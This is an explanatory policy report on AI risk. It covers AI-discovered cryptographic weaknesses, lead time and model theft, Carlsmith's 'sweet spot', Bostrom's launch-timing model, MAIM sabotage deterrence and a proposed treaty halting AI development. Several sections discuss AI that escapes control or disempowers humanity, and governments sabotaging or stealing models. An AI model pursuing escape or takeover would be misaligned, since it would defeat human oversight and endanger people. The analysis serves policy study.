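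### The encryption findings of 2026

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. Two widely used kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, would fail against a large enough quantum computer. Standards bodies therefore chose "post-quantum" replacements, based on different problems, before AI threatened the old methods.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

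Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

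These statements can all be true if an attack is possible in principle but needs a lot of work or computing power. Outsiders can't check this while the methods are secret. The joint statement contains nothing as alarming as US officials' claim that the companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards.

The planned dates for switching show how slow a repair can be even when the remedy already exists:

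| Systems | What has to change | Deadline | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From January 2027 | Under a month |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Everything, with critical systems first | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| High-value federal systems | How computers agree on secret keys | End of 2030 | 4 years |
| High-value federal systems | Digital signatures, which prove who sent something | End of 2031 | 5 years |
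| US national security systems | Everything | 2035 | More than 8 years |

A presidential order in June set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines, a change that Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) calls drastic. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a pilot project is not due to finish until the end of 2027. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the timetable for national security systems. Organisations have to find every device and program that uses the old cryptography, and many depend on suppliers who must switch first.

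Nobody knows how soon others will find the same weaknesses. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public ones by four to eight months, and these findings came from models that were not yet public. If others catch up in about a year, they could have the attack three years before the first federal deadline in the table. The one-year figure is a rough guess, because nobody has measured the lag for code-breaking, and such discoveries may take unusual expertise or a lot of compute.

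Even a quick switch would not protect information that has already been copied. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a diplomatic message must stay secret for 20 years, and a foreign government copies it today and learns to break the encryption five years from now. That government will be able to read the message for the remaining 15 years, whatever encryption the sender adopts next year.

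Still, the discovery came at a fortunate time. In a passage posted by Willison (2026) in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better moment, because the world was already choosing and adopting new ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an example from the same month, in which the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, and rejecting a proposed scheme is much easier than replacing one that billions of devices rely on.

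AI may also find weaknesses in the post-quantum encryption meant to replace current schemes. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on certain lattice-based schemes, a family that underlies much of post-quantum encryption. The attack would currently require quantum computing on an astronomical scale. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be judged by how easily they can change algorithms, not by their faith in any one of them.

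*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies, so adversaries may still find the weaknesses if responsible researchers slow down. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument can be judged on its merits.

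The argument is convincing here because defenders have something to switch to. Without a replacement, announcing a weakness would mostly show attackers where to look, and Prince's advice has already pointed them towards two families of codes. The research also gives state hackers something worth stealing from companies that can't reliably keep them out. The argument doesn't carry over to biology, because a weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone finds it, while an engineered pathogen can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

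### Which dangers are temporary

| Kind of attack | Does the danger have a temporary peak? | What could keep it high |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in software that someone maintains | Probably | Slow installation of repairs, or new code that adds flaws faster than defenders remove them |
| Exploiting software that nobody maintains | Only if the owner replaces it | Old equipment that is expensive to replace |
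| Breaking the encryption of new messages | Probably, if the replacements hold | AI that also breaks the new codes |
| Reading messages that someone has already copied | No, it lasts as long as the secrets matter | Nobody can encrypt the stolen copies again |
| Phishing and fraud | Not clearly | People can always make mistakes, and each new employee is a new target |
| Biological attack | Not without broad physical defences | Spreading access to capable AI, and slow vaccines and building work |

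The temporary peaks need not come at the same time, or during the transition at all. AI is already very strong at software, so the worst period for software flaws could come early, perhaps before AI reaches human level in most other work. It could be over by the time biological attacks become easier.

Conflict between governments might become more dangerous at two different times. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, when they need large arsenals to keep the peace and any war is large. If AI first shifts the balance from defence to attack and later shifts it back, governments could pass through that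 middle range twice.

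## Whether to pass through the period quickly or slowly

A long transition gives thieves, criminals and would-be dictators more time to use human-level AI, but it also leaves more time to repair software, secure the models and change the law. Under the hazard model described earlier, a transition three times as long carries more total risk unless going slowly also cuts the yearly hazard by more than two-thirds.

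Whether slowing down would reduce the yearly hazard depends on who slows down. If every developer did, while everyone else kept working on defences, the hazard should fall. If only the leading developer did, its rivals would keep catching up, and existing models would keep getting cheaper to copy and run.

### What a lead is worth

Lead time is how many months the leading developer or country is ahead of the next. A leader can spend some of it on testing, alignment research and security without losing first place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead".

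Suppose the leader needs *T* months at full speed to reach superintelligence. A rival with a fraction *f* of the leader's compute needs *G* months to match the leader's current model. If research speed is proportional to compute, the rival then needs another *T*/*f* months. The time the leader can spare is:

spare time = *G* + *T*/*f* − *T*

One argument for guarding models more closely uses an example of this kind. X has an AI that can do 90% of AI research and needs two more steps of four months each to reach superintelligence, so *T* is 8. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so the same steps would take it 40 months. Y would first need 18 months to build an equivalent AI, for a total of 58 months. If Y steals X's model, *G* falls to zero and Y needs only 40 months.

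| Y's compute compared with X's | Y's time with the stolen model | X's spare time | Y's time without it | X's spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 40 months | 32 months | 58 months | 50 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months | 34 months | 26 months |
| Equal | 8 months | None | 26 months | 18 months |

The theft always takes 18 months off X's lead, but if Y has a fifth of X's compute, it still finishes 32 months after X. On these central figures, X has no reason to panic. It would have one only if it were very unsure of the figures or its rival had nearly as many chips.

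The argument relies on uncertainty, but it makes a mistake with its ranges. X thinks each of its own steps will take between two and eight months, with 80% confidence. It knows less about Y, so it thinks each of Y's steps will take between 5 and 80 months. The argument then treats 5 to 80 months as the time Y needs to reach superintelligence, although that takes two steps. It makes the same mistake with Y's estimate for X. If both steps turn out fast or slow together, the correct ranges are twice as long:

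| | Time X needs | Time Y needs with the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| X's estimate | 4 to 16 months | 10 to 160 months |
| Y's estimate | 2 to 32 months | 20 to 80 months |

The ranges still overlap, so Y could win. If the logarithm of each time follows a bell curve and the two times are independent, Y has about a 9% chance of finishing first by either side's estimates. Without the theft, X would put the chance well below 1%, and Y would put it at about 4%. But if the uncertainty is mostly about how hard the research is, it will be hard or easy for both, and Y will almost never win with a fifth of the chips.

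A 9% chance of losing might frighten a government, and a cautious one would plan for the bad case. At the low end of X's estimates, Y needs 10 months with the stolen model and 22 without it. X could then put 20% of its compute into safety work and still finish at the same time as Y after a theft, or 64% without a theft.

The fear also depends on how much it matters to finish second. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a lead is decisive only if AI improves itself extremely fast after some threshold. Otherwise, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI. If takeoff is that fast, the essay adds, the winner will have no time to correct a model's faults before the next model arrives, and probably won't control what it has built. But an intermediate takeoff of a year or two might leave time for some corrections and still make a lead of several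 months very valuable.

Real leads are much shorter than X's 18 months. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that the lead is only a few months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Six months would be enough for some extra testing, but probably not for reliable protection against state hackers, which seems to need years of work.

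Developers therefore have to improve security before their lead becomes valuable. Suppose a company with weak security builds an AI that makes research ten times faster, a rival government steals it, and only then does the home government impose strict security on the company. Later models are protected from theft, but the rival already has an AI that speeds up its research, so the home government feels it has to hurry. If the company had had strong security from the start, the home government would have had a longer lead and been better placed to negotiate a slowdown.

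### Whether rivals should see each other's models

Some people who study AI risk doubt that better security would calm a race. Suppose two governments have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each invests more as a precaution, then raises its investment again when it notices the other doing the same. Nuclear powers that can count each other's weapons have less reason to escalate in this way, and spies who steal models might also calm a race by showing each government what the other has. A government also has less reason to rush if its rivals can copy the result immediately.

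The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a stolen model gives the thief its abilities, while inspecting a missile doesn't give the inspector a missile. The thief can then use the model to speed up AI research on a second set of datacentres. The people who want rivals to see each other's models accept that this is an important argument against letting models spread. They answer that compute probably matters more than weights, which would make AI more like missiles. But if that's right, governments could learn much of what they need by counting each other's datacentres, without stealing models.

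Each side could also let the other use its best model through a limited service. But neither side could easily tell whether the other was offering its best model or had weakened it on purpose. Inspectors stationed inside the companies could check, although they might also leak what they learned.

Misuse is a strong reason to prefer inspection to theft. Each government that steals a model has to keep its copy away from criminals, terrorists and insiders plotting to seize power. If five governments each hold a copy, the model could leak from any of them, and how soon it does may depend on the least careful one. Openness could also help prevent a seizure of power. If the world learned quickly that X was close to superintelligence, the public and other governments could press X to share power before it was too late.

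### The "sweet spot"

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes what he calls a "sweet spot" in the growth of AI. AI in this zone is capable enough to improve safety radically, but people's precautions still prevent it from disempowering humanity. It could help in three ways:

- It could do alignment research and strengthen the world's defences, for example by securing software, watching for new diseases and developing protective equipment.
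- It could help people measure and forecast how dangerous the next models will be.
- It could help governments agree to hold back, for example by finding deals both sides would accept and designing ways to check them.

He suggests that if people can restrain AI development for only a limited time, the sweet spot may be the best time to do it. Pausing earlier would leave people with only weaker AI to work with, while pausing later would mean working with systems that might be able to take over.

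Carlsmith is worried about AI that escapes human control, so his definition doesn't cover what AI could do for a malicious person. An AI that couldn't overthrow humanity by itself might still help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's systems. It would also be a valuable target for theft, since he notes that AI in this zone could probably drive rapid progress towards more capable AI. Thieves and plotters may therefore gain most from AI in the same months that it is most useful for safety. Developers who pause in this zone should expect more attempts at theft and will need better security than they had when they entered it.

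The overlap also helps defenders, because secure software and quick detection of diseases protect against human attackers as well as rogue AI. A long stay in the sweet spot would reduce misuse if people spent it building these defences. If they spent it only on alignment research, AI might obey its holder more reliably while software and hospitals remained as exposed as before.

Carlsmith isn't confident that people will benefit from a sweet spot. AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over. The sweet spot might exist but be too brief to matter, or people might fail to get useful safety work out of the AI. It may also be hard to tell when AI has reached the sweet spot. And AI might become able to speed up capabilities research well before it can do much for safety. This last worry seems realistic because AI is very good at software and weak at open-ended research,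 though its skill at software should also help to secure computers early.

He also doubts that there is a fixed amount of restraint to save for the best moment. An early slowdown could give governments practice, allies and working inspections that make the next one easier. He writes that developers who race ahead while promising to slow down at the last minute "justifiably invite skepticism". A company with the best model in the world, investors to satisfy and a rival six months behind would find it very hard to slow down.

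### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching it would lengthen their lives on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

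People can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if they launch today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. Bostrom's basic model gives the best time to wait, *t*, as:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research halves it every year, so *r* is about 0.69. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, the best wait is about 2.6 years. Waiting would be pointless if research removed only 1% of the risk each year, and a long wait would be unnecessary if research removed nearly all of it in a few months.

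In this model, misuse raises the death rate before superintelligence. If each year carried a 10% chance of an attack that killed 15% of the world's people, the yearly death rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points, or about 120 million expected deaths a year. That would shorten the best wait by only eight months, to 1.9 years. In Bostrom's framework, the danger of misuse is a reason to hurry, but a fairly weak one unless the attacks are on that scale.

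The model also assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. If people could still misuse an obedient superintelligence, hurrying would prevent less of the harm, or none of it.

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before human-level AI from a pause after it, and he sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. The first weeks or months would be very productive, the next year or so less so, and later years much less. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years.

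He puts the pause at about the same point as Carlsmith's sweet spot, but is more worried about staying there. AI near human level could spread biological weapons, enable huge drone swarms or set off a major war, and these dangers are reasons for a shorter pause. A pause would also leave people exposed to misuse of existing AI that better AI might have helped prevent. If a government imposed the pause but exempted national security, more AI work would move to the military, with less public oversight and a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup.

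Bostrom prefers the leading developer to pause by itself, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But by then at least two developers have the dangerous AI, so a thief has more than one place to steal it from. The pause will have helped prevent misuse only if the leader, or society, used those months well.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as arguing for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. An obvious objection is that Bostrom's model gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse the risk of extinction too, and that the best date overall depends on factors the paper leaves out.

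Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom overstates how much people alive now would lose by waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, which is less than a third of Bostrom's rate. For humanity as a whole, he estimates a yearly risk of about 0.1% of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, another year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve that for at least several years. But he accepts that biological risk may grow as AI spreads, which he says is a reason to pause earlier rather than later, if at all.

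In practice, he differs from Bostrom on that last point. Pausing adds little risk of misuse if developers do it before AI can help an amateur make a plague. If they pause afterwards, anyone may be able to get that AI within months, whatever the leading developer does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival governments will slow one another down by force, or the threat of it. A country that feared a rival was about to gain permanent dominance, or lose control of its AI, could sabotage the rival's project. Every government would know this, so none would dare to try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

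Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. A government would begin by spying on a developer's messages and staff. It might then steal model weights or secretly damage a training run, for example by making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on datacentres and power stations, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the steps in advance, build datacentres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance.

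They argue that the situation already exists, because datacentres are easy to see and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Deterrence would work only if the threats were believable. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz points out that every major government would have to take superintelligence seriously, and know that the others did too. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is also much harder to recognise than a bomb, so a government could persuade itself that a rival hadn't reached the threshold. Even successful sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, since developers keep backups and AI will increasingly check for errors that a human saboteur introduces.

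Better defences would weaken deterrence further. Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable because it depends on governments not learning to protect their projects. If AI eventually makes well-maintained software very hard to attack, as some people expect, the cyberattacks on the lower steps of the ladder would stop working, and governments would have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

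The scheme makes it more dangerous for a foreign government to attempt world domination. But it relies on governments being able to spy on AI companies, while Hendrycks and colleagues also want those companies to keep their weights from terrorists. A developer would need security strong enough to stop criminals but too weak to stop a major state, which is roughly RAND's SL3. Many attackers have capabilities between those of the two groups, and a flaw that one country's spies use can also let in others. Stealing weights is an especially bad form of sabotage, because it leaves the original project intact and creates another copy to protect.

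Deterrence might also lengthen the transition. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will postpone superintelligence, although they don't want it to last for decades. Human-level AI would meanwhile spread to more people, so their plan needs strict control of chips and dangerous models to limit misuse. The threat of foreign sabotage would also do little to protect citizens from their own government if it used AI only at home and stopped short of building superintelligence.

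### Halting before human-level AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide agreement to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. The halt could last for decades. Its main rules would be:

| Activity | Rule |
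|---|---|
| Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training that uses 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence | Banned |

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. The plan also bans research because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Without the ban, the limit would have to fall about threefold a year to offset these improvements.

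Scher and colleagues want to stop early because controlling training is easier than controlling use. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors have to watch everyone who might run it. They also expect a period when AI can attack important systems but hasn't yet helped secure them all, and a halt before that period could avoid it.

It may be too late to avoid the period completely. Models that are very good at hacking already exist, some with public weights, and a ban on training better ones wouldn't recall them. The limit on chips wouldn't catch every small user either. The thief in the earlier example, who ran one stolen copy on 16 rented chips, might be just within the rules. A halt today would still prevent newer and more dangerous abilities from appearing and give defenders time to deal with the present ones. So it would do more against biological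 attacks that need better AI than against hacking that today's models can already do.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a treaty would be ineffective, because armies want the dangerous abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks a race to superintelligence may differ from an ordinary arms race. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes ahead alone, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

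Suppose that surviving as the winner is worth 1 to a country, and surviving in a world that both sides shape is worth *m*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9*m*. Restraint is better if *m* is above about 0.56, so a country might hold back even without a treaty, provided it trusted its rival to do the same. If the rival is rushing, though, the country will want to rush too. Because each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, a government that announces that its rival will never cooperate makes cooperation less likely.

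This reasoning depends on the danger from AI itself. Without the risk of extinction, rushing is worth 1 and restraint is worth only *m*, which is less than 1. A government that feared only misuse by its enemies would want to win the race, unless it expected the misuse to hurt the winner too, as a pandemic would. The same is true of leaders who don't believe AI could escape control.

An agreement would also have to deal with people who ignored it. Carlsmith calculates that if the leaders stopped while methods kept improving at their recent pace, an outsider with 10% of their compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Outsiders with few chips might progress more slowly than the whole industry did, but AI that helps with research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks chip controls could hold for at least a few years but is much less sure they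 could hold for decades. From the standpoint of misuse, the worst result would be a halt that law-abiding developers respected while a secret project overtook them, because whoever ran that project would have AI that no one else could match.

Before a halt can end safely, somebody has to judge whether the next model is safe, and may need to see its developer's most valuable secrets. An inspector from a rival country could pass these on, which Carlsmith sees as a serious barrier to agreement between hostile governments. The inspecting body would also be a new target for thieves, because it would hold secrets from every participating developer.

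The strongest objection concerns capture. Carlsmith worries that international controls might push AI into a single project, or require one country to dominate the rest by force. Scher and colleagues admit that people could abuse the monitoring, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. An agreement that forbade dangerous training would give its administrators no superintelligence to misuse, unless it also set up a single world project to build one.
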